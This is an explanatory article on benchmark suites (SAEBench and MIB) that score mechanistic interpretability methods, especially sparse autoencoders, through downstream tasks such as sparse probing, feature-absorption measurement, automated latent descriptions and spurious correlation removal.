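# Benchmark suites that score interpretability methods by downstream tasks

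## What the suites test and why they were built

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from the computations inside it. Its methods produce claims about language models, such as that one direction in a model's internal state represents a concept, or that a few components carry out an entire task. These claims are hard to check because nobody has a list of what a language model contains. Benchmark suites check them indirectly, by putting each finding to use in a test called a downstream task. For example, if a method has found where a model represents gender, deleting what it found should stop a classifier that reads the model's internal state from relying on gender.

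The two suites most relevant here are SAEBench and the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB). SAEBench, which first appeared in December 2024, scores sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for breaking a model's internal state into parts. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) calls it the de facto standard for evaluating them. MIB, from 2025, covers a wider range of methods and scores how well they locate the parts of a model that carry out a task or hold a particular piece of information.

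### Looking inside a model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer reads these vectors and adds its output to them. The running vector at each token position is called the residual stream. An activation is any value the model computes, in the residual stream or inside a layer. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

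Given the prompt "Paris is in the country of", a small model such as Google's Gemma-2-2B can answer "France". The vector at the token "Paris" probably carries the information that later layers need for this answer, along with other facts, such as that people in Paris speak French. But the numbers in the vector are unlabeled, so researchers need a way to tell which of them carry which information.

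One way to look for a concept in a model's activations is to train a probe, a simple classifier that reads the concept from them. For example, a researcher collects the activation vectors for many city names, labels each city as French or not, and fits a weighted sum of the vector's entries that is positive for the French ones. If the probe also works on cities it was not fitted to, the concept can be read from the vector. But this does not show that the model uses the concept. The researcher supplied the labels, and the probe may have found a pattern that no later layer uses.

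Ablation tests more directly what the model uses. It replaces part of the model's internal state with zero, with its average over many inputs, or with its value on another input. If the model no longer answers "France" after a certain direction is removed, the answer seems to have depended on that direction. However, the model may never produce a zero there by itself, so the failure can come from general damage. The model may also store the same fact in two places, so that removing one copy changes nothing even though the model normally uses it.

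An interchange intervention requires a more specific prediction than ablation, where the researcher predicts only that something will break. The researcher runs the model on a text about Tokyo, saves part of the vector at "Tokyo", and writes it over the same part of the vector at "Paris" while the model processes the Paris prompt. If that part holds the city's country and nothing else, the model should now answer "Japan" when asked about the country and still answer "French" when asked about the language. The researcher has to specify in advance which new answer will appear and which old one will stay.

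### Sparse autoencoders and their training

Reading a vector one entry at a time mostly fails, because a single entry tends to respond to several unrelated things. Many researchers explain this with the superposition hypothesis, which *Sparse Transformer* (2026) states as the claim that any activation vector has a unique representation as a sparse linear combination of feature vectors. Under this hypothesis, a model has far more concepts than its vectors have entries and represents each concept as a direction, which works because only a few concepts are present at once.

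A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to find these directions. In its basic form it has an encoder, a decoder and a loss:

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_D h + b_D$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|h\|_1$$

Here $x$ is an activation vector from the model. The encoder turns it into a much longer vector $h$, using ReLU to set negative entries to zero. Each entry of $h$ is a latent, which fires when it is above zero. The decoder rebuilds the activation by adding up the directions (columns of $W_D$) of the latents that fire, each multiplied by its latent's value. The number of latents is the SAE's width, and the average number that fire on a token is its L0.

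The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error. The second pushes the latents towards zero, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly. Ideally the second term would count the latents that fire, but a count changes in jumps and so provides no useful gradient for training. The basic SAE penalises the sum of the latents' values instead. The decoder directions also need a fixed length, because otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by making every latent smaller and every direction longer. Later designs change these details. For example, a TopK SAE drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest latents, while a Matryoshka SAE trains nested dictionaries of several sizes at once.

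Researchers hope an SAE will split the vector at "Paris" into a few pieces such as "city in France" and "capital". Training can't directly reward an SAE for finding the model's true features, because nobody knows what those are in a real language model. It instead uses reconstruction error and sparsity as proxies, since both can be computed from $x$, $\hat{x}$ and $h$. *Sparse Transformer* observes that without ground truth, no one can verify whether a latent is a genuine feature or a geometric artefact of the reconstruction. Ground truth is available only in artificial settings, such as Chanin's, which scores SAEs on synthetic vectors that a program mixed from 16,384 known directions.

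### Why good reconstruction is not enough

The full *SAEBench* paper (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) argues against trusting the proxies because an SAE of infinite width with an L0 of 1 could in theory reconstruct perfectly and give no insight into the model. Such an SAE could have one decoder direction of length 1 for every direction in which an activation can point. Each latent would compute the dot product of the activation $x$ with its own direction, and only the latent with the largest dot product would fire. That latent's direction $u$ points exactly along $x$, so its value is the length of $x$, and the decoder returns $\|x\|u$, which is $x$ itself.

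This SAE has zero error and only one active latent, so nothing could beat it on the two proxies together. Yet its dictionary is a lookup table. "Paris" would activate different latents in two different sentences, neither latent would have anything in common with the one for "Lyon", and no latent would stand for France. SAEBench also includes a baseline that fails on sparsity, principal component analysis, which is a standard way of rotating data onto its main axes. It too reconstructs perfectly, but with about as many active components as the vector has entries.

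The sparsity penalty also distorts real, finite dictionaries. Suppose an SAE has one latent for Paris and another for European cities. Both should fire on "Paris", but the penalty is lower if the Paris latent's direction also includes the European part and the general latent doesn't fire. Training tends to find such solutions, which researchers call feature absorption. The general latent then looks like it represents European cities but fails to fire on some of them for no apparent reason. Karvonen and colleagues therefore treat a good trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction as necessary but not sufficient. In their results, Matryoshka SAEs did slightly worse on that trade-off but better on most of the other metrics.

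By 2024 researchers had proposed a series of new SAE designs, arguing for most of them on the basis of that trade-off. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), announcing the first version of *SAEBench*, wrote that the core challenge was that "we don't know how to measure how good an SAE is". Chanin explains that progress on SAEs comes from small comparisons, such as between penalties or activation functions, and that later work builds on whichever variant won, so errors accumulate if the metric is wrong. *MIB* (2025) describes a similar problem outside SAEs, where researchers often compare new methods with old ones through ad hoc evaluations, with metrics that may not generalise.

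Downstream tasks only partly answer this complaint. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, separates four things that a good result might mean: that the SAE recovered the true structure, that people can understand its latents, that the latents take part in the model's computation, or that they are useful for some task. None of these guarantees the others. A downstream score is direct evidence of usefulness, and how much evidence it gives for the other three depends on the design of the task.

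### The common form of a test

Nearly all the tests in both suites have the same four parts. The first is the submitted object, which is an SAE in SAEBench and either a circuit or a featurizer in MIB. A circuit is a subset of the model's components and connections. A featurizer is any map from a hidden vector to a new set of features, such as an SAE, a rotation of the vector, or a map that leaves the vector unchanged.

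The second part is a labelled dataset, which stands in for the missing ground truth. The true features of Gemma-2-2B are unknown, but facts such as which country Paris is in are known and can be labelled. The tests therefore cover only labelled concepts, and Karvonen and colleagues concede that their labelled tasks examine only a fraction of each SAE's latents. The model must also have learned the concept, so MIB concentrates on pairs of model and task where the model is right at least 75% of the time.

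Third comes an operation, such as the ones in the Paris example. With an SAE there is a complication, because the reconstruction is never exact. If a test edits the latents from $h$ to $h'$ and puts the decoder's output back into the model, the measured effect mixes the edit with the damage from everything the SAE failed to reconstruct. The remedy is to add only the difference:

$$x' = x + W_D(h' - h)$$

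SAEBench keeps the error term in two of its removal tasks. It omits the term in its swapping task because Karvonen and colleagues found that keeping it lowered the scores. That reason is debatable, and without the error term, the swapping scores reflect the quality of the reconstruction as well as the quality of the swap.

The last part is the score. Raw accuracies are hard to compare across tasks, so several of the metrics place the result between a floor and a ceiling:

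$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{result} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

In SAEBench's test of spurious correlation removal, a score of 0 corresponds to the accuracy of a deliberately biased classifier, and a score of 1 to that of a classifier trained on the right concept. If these accuracies were 60% and 95%, and removing some latents raised the biased classifier's accuracy to 74%, the score would be 14/35, or 0.4. MIB scales a circuit's faithfulness in the same way, from 0 for a model with everything ablated to 1 for the full model.

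The choice of floor can inflate a method's score. SAEBench's loss recovered metric replaces an activation with its SAE reconstruction and measures how well the model still predicts text. Its ceiling is the intact model's loss, and its floor is the loss after setting the activation to zero, which is a very low floor. Suppose the loss is 2.5 for the intact model, 12.5 with the activation zeroed, and 3.0 with the reconstruction. The score is 0.95, even though the 0.5 rise in loss increases the model's perplexity (roughly, the number of plausible next tokens) by 65%.

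### What SAEBench contains

SAEBench groups its eight metrics under four capabilities. Sparse probing and feature absorption measure concept detection. Automated interpretability is both a metric and a capability. In this test, a language model describes a latent, and a judge model tries to predict from the description when the latent fires. The reconstruction capability also has one metric, loss recovered. The other four metrics measure disentanglement, or whether separate concepts sit in separate latents: spurious correlation removal (SCR), targeted probe perturbation (TPP), unlearning, and RAVEL, the source of the Paris example. SAEBench deliberately does not merge the eight metrics into one number, because users want different things from an SAE and any weighting would be arbitrary.

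The suite also comes with over 200 SAEs to compare against. They cover seven designs, three widths (about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents) and six target values of L0 from 20 to 640. All were trained on the residual stream in the middle of a model, at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B or layer 8 of Pythia-160M, a much smaller open model. The training used the same 500 million tokens in the same order for each SAE, so differences in score should come from the SAEs, not the data. The main comparisons use Gemma-2-2B. On Pythia-160M, the metrics that need labelled concepts gave quite different patterns, which Karvonen and colleagues attribute to the small model's weaker ability to handle concepts such as professions and spelling.

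Speed was a design requirement. On one consumer graphics card, an NVIDIA RTX 3090, the full set takes about 110 minutes for an SAE with 16,000 latents, after 152 minutes of setup that later SAEs can reuse. RAVEL and feature absorption account for 71 of the 110 minutes. The current package, SAE Bench 0.6.0, adds a second version of sparse probing, which according to Chanin uses 113 datasets instead of the original 5. This addition raises the running time to 115 minutes and the setup time to 177.

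### What MIB contains

MIB has two tracks. In the circuit localisation track, a method has to find the components and connections that matter for a task. In the causal variable localisation track, it has to find where the model stores one intermediate quantity, such as the carry in addition, which is one when the last digits sum to ten or more. A researcher might claim that certain features of a certain hidden vector hold the carry, and an interchange intervention then tests the claim.

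Four tasks appear in both tracks. Indirect object identification uses sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Arithmetic consists of adding and subtracting numbers of up to two digits. The multiple-choice task is to identify the colour of an object that the prompt has just described, which tests the skill of picking an option separately from knowledge of the world. The AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC) has an easy and a hard set of school science questions. *MIB* explains that it includes the first two tasks because researchers had studied them heavily and the other two because researchers had not. The causal variable track adds RAVEL, which covers the country, continent and language of cities.

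The language models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, which range from 117 million to 8 billion parameters. The circuit track adds a fifth, an InterpBench model trained to contain a known circuit. It is the only model for which the benchmark can compare a submission with the true circuit.

Participants get training, validation and public test data for every task. The four shared tasks also have a private test set, which participants can reach only by uploading their circuits or featurizers to an online leaderboard. For indirect object identification, the private set uses names and objects that appear in neither the training data nor the public test, so a method that had only fitted particular names would lose points. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that the private set has 1,000 examples for indirect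 object identification but 50 for the multiple-choice task. An accuracy of 80% measured on 50 questions has a standard error of nearly six percentage points, so small differences in accuracy on the multiple-choice task mean little. The BlackboxNLP shared task, a public competition on MIB, drew four teams with ten methods, and the leaderboard stayed open afterwards.

### Four kinds of operation

The capabilities and tracks reflect how each suite's creators think about their subject. Grouping the tests by what they do to the model shows more clearly what a score is evidence for.

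| Operation | Test | Suite | What the test does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Sparse probing | SAEBench | Classifies labelled texts from a few latents |
| Reading | Feature absorption | SAEBench | Looks for gaps in the latents that track a word's first letter |
| Reading | Automated interpretability | SAEBench | Predicts from a written description when a latent fires |
| Removing | SCR | SAEBench | Deletes an unwanted cue, such as gender, from a classifier |
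| Removing | TPP | SAEBench | Deletes one class and checks that the others survive |
| Removing | Unlearning | SAEBench | Suppresses hazardous biology knowledge and checks other subjects |
| Swapping | RAVEL | Both | Changes one fact about an entity and checks the others |
| Swapping | Causal variable localisation | MIB | Changes one intermediate value and checks the answer |
| Cutting down | Circuit localisation | MIB | Ablates everything outside a circuit and checks the behaviour |

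The table omits loss recovered because this metric uses the SAE only for reconstruction. It is essentially the training proxy measured at the model's output.

Reading tests show that a concept can be found in a few latents, but like any probe, they don't show that the model uses it. Removal tests are more demanding because erasing a concept by setting latents to zero requires finding all the latents that carry it, whereas steering a model's answer may take only a few. However, SCR and TPP measure the effect of removal on a probe, not on the model's own output. Of SAEBench's eight metrics, only loss recovered, unlearning and RAVEL run the model with a changed internal state, while both of MIB's tracks do so throughout.

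Karvonen and colleagues also distinguish practical tasks from diagnostic ones. They describe most of their own tasks as relevant to existing problems and some, such as sparse probing and feature absorption, as diagnostic. "Most" is generous, because although someone might want to remove hazardous knowledge from a model or gender from a hiring classifier, making a model believe that Paris is in Japan has no obvious practical use. MIB's tasks are diagnostic in the same sense. Nobody needs an interpretability method to add 13 and 25, but such tasks are useful for testing because the right answer is never in doubt.

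## Tasks that read concepts: sparse probing, feature absorption and description scoring

SAEBench has three tests that read concepts from an SAE's latents without changing the model. Sparse probing starts with a labelled concept and looks for a latent that tracks it. The absorption test looks for cases of the concept that such a latent misses. Description scoring starts with a randomly chosen latent and checks whether a language model can describe what makes it fire.

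### Sparse probing

An ordinary probe can combine all the entries of a vector, so high accuracy shows only that the concept is somewhere in the vector. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) limited the probe to $k$ neurons to find which ones carried a concept, and SAEBench does the same with SAE latents. If a probe on a single latent is accurate, that latent tracks the concept closely, even though the SAE's training never used the labels.

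Suppose the concept is "this text is in French". SAEBench takes 4,000 labelled texts for training and 1,000 for testing, and cuts each one to 128 tokens. It encodes the activation at every token and averages each latent over the text, so that text $j$ becomes one long vector $\bar h_j$ with an entry for every latent. For each latent $i$, it then compares the average over the French texts $T_1$ with the average over the other texts $T_0$:

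$$\Delta_i = \left| \frac{1}{|T_1|}\sum_{j \in T_1} \bar h_{j,i} - \frac{1}{|T_0|}\sum_{j \in T_0} \bar h_{j,i} \right|$$

The $k$ latents with the largest differences go into a logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, and the score is its accuracy on the test texts. SAEBench runs the test with $k$ equal to 1, 2 and 5. The main results use $k=1$, where the probe is a threshold on one number.

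This way of choosing latents takes little compute, and Karvonen and colleagues adopted it because Gurnee and colleagues had found that it works about as well as more complex methods. But it favours latents with large values. Suppose one latent is 1 on every French text and 0 on all others, while another varies a lot and averages 22 on French texts and 20 on the rest. The first separates the two classes perfectly, but a one-latent probe would use the second, because its averages differ by more, and would classify poorly. An SAE can therefore contain an ideal latent for a concept and still get a low score.

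The 35 tasks come from five datasets, which cover professions in short biographies, product categories and sentiment in Amazon reviews, the language of European Parliament proceedings, the programming language of code on GitHub, and the topics of news articles. In each task, the probe separates one class from the others in its dataset. SAEBench drops the first 150 characters of each GitHub file, a crude way to keep the probe from classifying files by their licence headers instead of their code.

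Chanin ran the test on an SAE with about 16,000 latents from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's open collection of SAEs. Average accuracy was 0.756 with one latent, 0.804 with two and 0.871 with five, which suggests that many of these concepts are spread over several latents. For comparison, Karvonen and colleagues got 0.65 when they probed individual entries of the residual stream at the same layer.

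### The version with 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 yes-or-no classification datasets to test whether probes trained on SAE latents outperform probes trained on raw activations. The SAE probes mostly did not. The tasks include whether a headline ran on the front page, whether a named athlete plays basketball, whether a place in New York is in Manhattan and whether a sentence is grammatical. The *sae-probes* package on PyPI turns these datasets into a benchmark for any SAE that SAELens can load, and this benchmark is SAEBench's second version of sparse probing.

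It selects latents by the same mean difference but changes three other steps. First, it uses only the latents at the last token instead of averaging over the text, since the model has processed everything else by then. Second, the logistic regression has an L1 penalty, which pushes unhelpful weights to zero. The strength of the penalty is whichever of ten values works best in cross-validation, on data held back from training. Chanin explains that this makes the results less sensitive to the probe's training settings, while the larger number of datasets makes the average less noisy. Third, Kantamneni and colleagues measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC) instead of accuracy. The AUC is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gets 0.5. The SAEBench version reports both.

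### Good probing scores for the wrong reason

Relying on the last token caused a problem in one of the 113 datasets, where the task is to distinguish ChatGPT's text from human text. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent with an AUC of 0.82 that fires mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The AI texts tend to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space, so the latent does well without representing anything about authorship. Another latent recognised headlines from the Obama years with an AUC of 0.78, although it is described as firing on strings of numbers.

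A latent can also track a narrower concept than its score suggests. One of the tasks is to detect the phrase "living room" in English sentences, and the best latent had an AUC of 0.99. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the test sentences into French, the AUC fell to 0.64 because the latent doesn't fire on the French phrase at all.

The opposite error, a latent that is too broad, is just as hard to detect, because the score depends on which negative examples the dataset includes. If a task separates attorneys from four other professions, a latent that fires on all legal language could score very well, since the dataset may contain no text about judges or contracts.

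With one latent per task, the 35 tasks test at most 35 of an SAE's 16,000 latents, or about 0.2%. Even sae-probes, with five latents per task, uses at most 565, or about 3.5%. The other latents might represent concepts nobody has labelled, or nothing. Finally, both versions use only the encoder's output, so shuffling the decoder directions would not change the scores.

### Why sparsity leads to absorption

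Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named feature absorption and proved that the sparsity penalty rewards it. Suppose the model has one direction $f_1$ for "starts with S" and another, $f_2$, for "snake", both of length 1 and at right angles. Ignoring everything else, the activation at "sun" is $f_1$ and the activation at "snake" is $f_1 + f_2$. Now consider two latents with these encoder directions $e$ and decoder directions $w$, where $\delta$ runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption):

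$$e_1 = f_1 - \delta f_2, \qquad e_2 = f_2$$

$$w_1 = f_1, \qquad w_2 = f_2 + \delta f_1$$

At "snake", the first latent ("starts with S") has the value $1-\delta$ and the second ("snake") has the value 1. The decoder returns $(1-\delta)f_1 + f_2 + \delta f_1 = f_1 + f_2$, so the reconstruction is perfect for any $\delta$. But the penalty depends on the sum of the two latents, which is $2-\delta$. The penalty is lowest at $\delta=1$, where the first latent doesn't fire on "snake" and the second carries both directions. Nothing changes at "sun", so the first latent still looks like a detector for words that start with S.

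The proof lets $w_2$ have a length greater than 1, which a real SAE usually prevents. The incentive for absorption remains if the length is fixed at 1, because the "snake" latent then needs a value of $\sqrt{2}$ under full absorption, for a total of about 1.41 instead of 2. TopK SAEs have no sparsity penalty, but an inactive latent frees one of the $k$ places for another. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in SAEs they trained on artificial data using BatchTopK, a close relative of TopK.

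Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in a Gemma Scope SAE at layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B. One latent fires on most words that start with S but not on "short", where a latent for variants of that word fires instead. The "short" latent points only slightly along the "starts with S" direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.12, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of that direction. Switching it off greatly weakened the model's preference for S as the first letter of "short". When they first removed the "starts with S" part from its decoder direction, switching it off had no significant effect. This is good evidence that the model was getting the first letter from the "short" latent.

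### The first-letter test

SAEBench measures absorption on first letters because the right answer is always known. It takes every token in the model's vocabulary that consists of English letters, puts it into the prompt "{word} has the first letter:", and records the residual stream at the word. It trains one ordinary probe per letter on 80% of the tokens and keeps the other 20% for testing. The direction of the S probe, $p$, serves as the true "starts with S" direction.

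SAEBench next uses sparse probing to find the main latents for each letter. The best single latent is always included. SAEBench then raises $k$ one step at a time and adds the next latent whenever it increases the probe's F1 score by more than 0.03. (F1 combines the share of the probe's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds.) Allowing several main latents keeps the test from penalising harmless splitting. For example, one SAE has separate latents for lowercase and capital L, and together they cover the letter well.

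For each test token, SAEBench works out how much every latent contributes to the letter's direction. Latent $i$, with value $h_i$ and a decoder direction $w_i$ of length 1, contributes $c_i = h_i\, w_i \cdot p$. A token gets an absorption score above 0 only if it meets three conditions:

1. The ordinary probe recognises the first letter.
2. The main latents together contribute less than the activation itself has along $p$.
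3. Other latents with positive contributions make up at least a set share of what the activation has along $p$.

If $M$ is the set of main latents and $A$ the set of absorbing latents from the third condition, the score is:

$$\text{absorption} = \frac{\sum_{i \in A} c_i}{\sum_{i \in A} c_i + \sum_{i \in M} c_i}$$

Suppose the activation at "snake" has 8 units along the "starts with S" direction. The main latent contributes 1, the "snake" latent contributes 6, and the SAE fails to reconstruct the last unit. The score is 6/7, or about 0.86. If the main latent fully covers nine other S words, they score 0, and the mean over the ten words is about 0.09. SAEBench reports one minus the mean, here 0.91, so that higher is better, as in its other tests.

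| Setting | Default |
|---|---|
| F1 gain needed to add a main latent | 0.03 |
| Most latents tried when looking for main latents | 10 |
| Smallest share that absorbing latents must contribute | 0 |
| Smallest cosine similarity between an absorbing latent and the probe | −1 |
| Most absorbing latents per token | The whole dictionary |

With the last three defaults, any latent that fires and points even slightly along the probe direction counts as absorbing. If the main latent contributes 6 and thirty unrelated latents contribute 0.1 each by chance, the score can be 3/9 even though no absorption has occurred. In practice the effect may be small. In a SAEBench result file on Hugging Face for a Matryoshka SAE at layer 0 of Gemma-2-2B, mean absorption is only 0.003 for Q and 0.01 for C.

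The same file lists scores of 0.84 for O and 0.76 for E, so the overall score of 0.226 hides very large differences between letters. The overall score is an unweighted average of the 26 letter scores, so X, with 102 tokens, counts as much as S, with 2,892.

### Why SAEBench dropped the ablation step

Chanin and colleagues' original metric also tested whether the model uses the absorbing latent. It was applied only to tokens where the probe recognised the letter and all the main latents were inactive. For each of these tokens, it estimated how much switching off each latent would lower the model's score for the right letter relative to the wrong ones. The token counted as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect had a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and its effect was at least 1.0 larger than the next latent's.

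This test stops working in later layers. Around layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B, the model copies the first letter from the word's position to the end of the prompt, where it outputs the answer. Switching off latents at the word's position then has no effect, even if absorption is still present. The original metric also missed absorption when the main latent fires weakly or when several latents absorb the feature together. Karvonen and colleagues report that these made up most cases in some SAEs. Measuring contributions along the probe direction avoids both problems and is faster. Chanin and colleagues had already described this alternative in an appendix.

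With the projection metric, the score no longer shows whether the model uses the information in the absorbing latent. In *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?*, Jakub Dvořák compared the projection and ablation metrics on a different property, whether a token starts with a capital letter. A version of the projection metric that counts a token only when one latent dominates gave an absorption rate of 0.12, compared with 0.03 for random directions. The ablation metric found no absorption in any of 727 tokens on Gemma-2-2B or 273 on Gemma-2-9B. Gemma-2-9B could do the task, with an accuracy of 0.91, and the ablation metric found absorption for spelling at the same layer.

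Dvořák acknowledges that this is a small effect on one property and one family of SAEs. The ablation metric also has a bias. On first letters, its absorption rate rose from 0.011 to 0.030 as the model's accuracy rose from 0.53 to 0.97, while the projection metric hardly changed. Projection therefore seems better for comparing SAEs across layers, provided readers don't treat the score as a measure of what the model relies on.

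Both metrics require the concept to be specified in advance. *A is for Absorption* covers only first letters, and the post *looking for feature absorption automatically* points out that absorption is hard to predict for other concepts. One can guess that a latent for words starting with S will split into capital and lowercase versions, but not that it will fail to activate on "short". A latent for deceptive behaviour could have similar gaps, but nobody has the complete set of labelled examples needed to find them.

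The absorption score also counts only words that do start with the letter, so it doesn't directly penalise a main latent for firing on the wrong words. Chanin and colleagues found that SAEs with a high L0 tend to have first-letter latents that miss few words but fire on many wrong ones, and such SAEs do well on absorption. In Dvořák's replication of the first-letter test, the absorption rate fell from 0.127 at an L0 of 22 to 0.010 at an L0 of 445. Chanin's audit leaves out absorption for the related reason that it diagnoses one failure and does not measure general quality.

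### Description scoring

Description scoring, which SAEBench calls automated interpretability or autointerp, needs no labelled concepts. SAEBench picks 1,000 latents at random from those that fire at all and runs the SAE on two million tokens of text. For each latent, a language model reads passages with the firing tokens marked and writes a short description, such as "references to female individuals". Some of the passages are ones on which the latent fires most strongly, and others are sampled with probability proportional to its activation value.

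A judge model receives this description and 14 unmarked passages in random order. Two are among the passages that activate the latent most strongly, two come from the draw that favours high values, and ten are random. The judge predicts which passages make the latent fire, and the score is the share of correct predictions. If it finds three of the four firing passages and wrongly picks one random passage, it is right on 12 of 14 and the score is 0.86. SAEBench uses GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, as the judge. The scores also depend on the choice of model and prompt.

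The scores are inflated because ten of the 14 passages are random. If the latent fires on none of those ten, a judge that always answers "no" scores 10 out of 14, or 0.71, without reading the description. Chanin measured 0.82 for the Gemma Scope SAE with 16,000 latents, which is only 0.37 when rescaled so that 0.71 becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1.

A latent can score low because the describer model wrote a wrong description. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that picks out places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, but GPT-4o described it as "names of researchers and scientific authors". A judge given that description would probably do badly, although the latent is one of the best in their study.

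High scores can be misleading too, since the four firing passages mostly show the latent's strongest activations. If a latent fires strongly on dogs and weakly on various unrelated things, the description "dogs" can still score well. The test is also unlikely to reveal cases where a latent fails to fire when it should. If a latent for European cities never fires on Paris, the test can detect this only if one of the 14 passages mentions Paris. And because SAEBench draws only from latents that fire, dead latents don't lower an SAE's score, even if they make up half of its dictionary.

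Latents also score well on this test for being easy to describe, whether or not they are useful. A latent that fires only on the word "snake" is very easy to describe, even if it has absorbed "starts with S" and the latent for that feature no longer fires on "snake". In Karvonen and colleagues' results, larger dictionaries generally got better description scores, while their absorption scores got worse for every design, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs.

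## Tasks that remove information: spurious correlations, single classes and hazardous knowledge

SAEBench's three removal tests are spurious correlation removal (SCR), targeted probe perturbation (TPP) and unlearning. SCR and TPP come from SHIFT, a method for removing a classifier's bias by hand.

### SHIFT: removing a bias by hand

When two signals always occur together in a classifier's training data, the classifier can learn the wrong one. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) built an extreme case from Bias in Bios, a dataset of short professional biographies labelled by profession and gender. In their training set, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman. They trained a linear classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, to tell the two professions apart, which it could do equally well by learning gender.

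Unlike the usual remedies, SHIFT does not need extra labelled examples that separate the two signals, such as biographies of male nurses. Marks and colleagues used SAEs to find 67 latents that strongly affected the classifier's output. For each latent, they looked at the texts on which it fires most strongly and the output tokens it affects most. They judged 55 latents irrelevant to profession, including some that promote female-associated words in biographies of women, and set these 55 to zero.

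They tested the result on a set with equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. A classifier that ignores gender should agree with the gender labels about 50% of the time. The last column gives the lowest profession accuracy among the four groups.

| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Agreement with gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
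| After SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After SHIFT and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| After removing 55 neurons instead | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The retraining used the same biased biographies, in which gender was still a perfect cue. If much gender information had remained, the classifier could have gone back to using it, but its agreement with gender fell slightly further. This is good evidence that the 55 latents held nearly all the gender information that the classifier could easily use. Removing neurons worked much worse, even though Marks and colleagues chose them using the balanced set's gender labels. They needed the labels because almost none of the neurons made sense to a person.

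### Spurious correlation removal

SHIFT works only if the SAE has separate latents for the two signals. If one latent fired on both female pronouns and nursing vocabulary, keeping it would preserve the bias and removing it would hurt the classifier. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) therefore turned SHIFT into a score for SAEs. On the professor and nurse task, a single TopK SAE raised profession accuracy from 59% to 90%, compared with 88% for the original set of 16 basic SAEs spread across the model.

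SCR, the automated version in SAEBench, has five steps:

1. Train a biased probe on texts in which two concepts always coincide, such as biographies of male professors and female nurses.
2. Train a second probe to detect the spurious concept, in this case gender.
3. Rank the SAE's latents by how much they contribute to the gender probe.
4. Set the top $N$ latents to zero.
5. Measure how accurately the biased probe now recognises professions on a balanced set.

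The ranking uses an attribution score. If $p$ is the gender probe's weight vector and $w_i$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$, the score is:

$$I_i = (w_i \cdot p)\,(\bar h_i^{+} - \bar h_i^{-})$$

Here $\bar h_i^{+}$ is the latent's average value on biographies of women and $\bar h_i^{-}$ its average on biographies of men. The first factor is how much the probe's output changes when the latent's value rises by one. The second is how much higher the latent's average value is for women than for men. Since the probe is linear and acts on the same layer as the SAE, removing the latent narrows the gap between the probe's average outputs for the two groups by exactly the product of these factors.

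Suppose a latent for the word "she" averages 1.5 higher on biographies of women and has a dot product of 0.4 with the probe. Its score is the product, 0.6. A latent that differs by 2.0 but has a dot product of 0.05 scores only 0.1. Chanin describes ranking latents by the difference in averages alone, which would put the second latent first. But when Chanin ran SAEBench on a Gemma Scope SAE, the SCR score was 0.287, against a published 0.284, so the two accounts probably describe the same procedure and one is loosely worded.

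The final score is the change in the biased probe's accuracy divided by the gap between its original accuracy (the floor) and the accuracy of a probe trained on the right concept (the ceiling). If accuracy rises from 0.62 to 0.75 and the ceiling is 0.95, the score is 0.13/0.33, or 0.39. The score is negative if accuracy falls, which can happen when the removed latents carried a lot of information about professions. A fall to 0.58 would give a score of −0.12.

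SAEBench averages the score over eight pairs of classes. Four are pairs of professions from Bias in Bios (professor and nurse, architect and journalist, surgeon and psychologist, attorney and teacher), with gender as the spurious concept. The other four are pairs of product categories from Amazon reviews, such as books and CDs, where the spurious concept is whether the review is positive.

### What the biased probe learns

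SCR can measure an improvement only if the biased probe relies on the concept that the test removes. On the balanced set, half the texts fit the pattern of the training data. For the other half, male nurses and female professors, any answer is right about one concept and wrong about the other. The probe's accuracies on profession and gender therefore add up to at most 1.5. A probe that gets 0.95 on profession can get at most 0.55 on gender, so removing gender would barely help it.

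Whether a biased probe relies more on gender or profession depends on the language model. In their paper on erasure tasks, Karvonen and colleagues trained biased probes on male and female architects and journalists. On Pythia-70M, the probe was more accurate on gender (0.86) than on profession (0.63). On Gemma-2-2B, it was more accurate on profession (0.80) than on gender (0.69). They therefore reversed the test for Gemma, removing latents for profession instead of gender, which raised gender accuracy to as much as 0.94.

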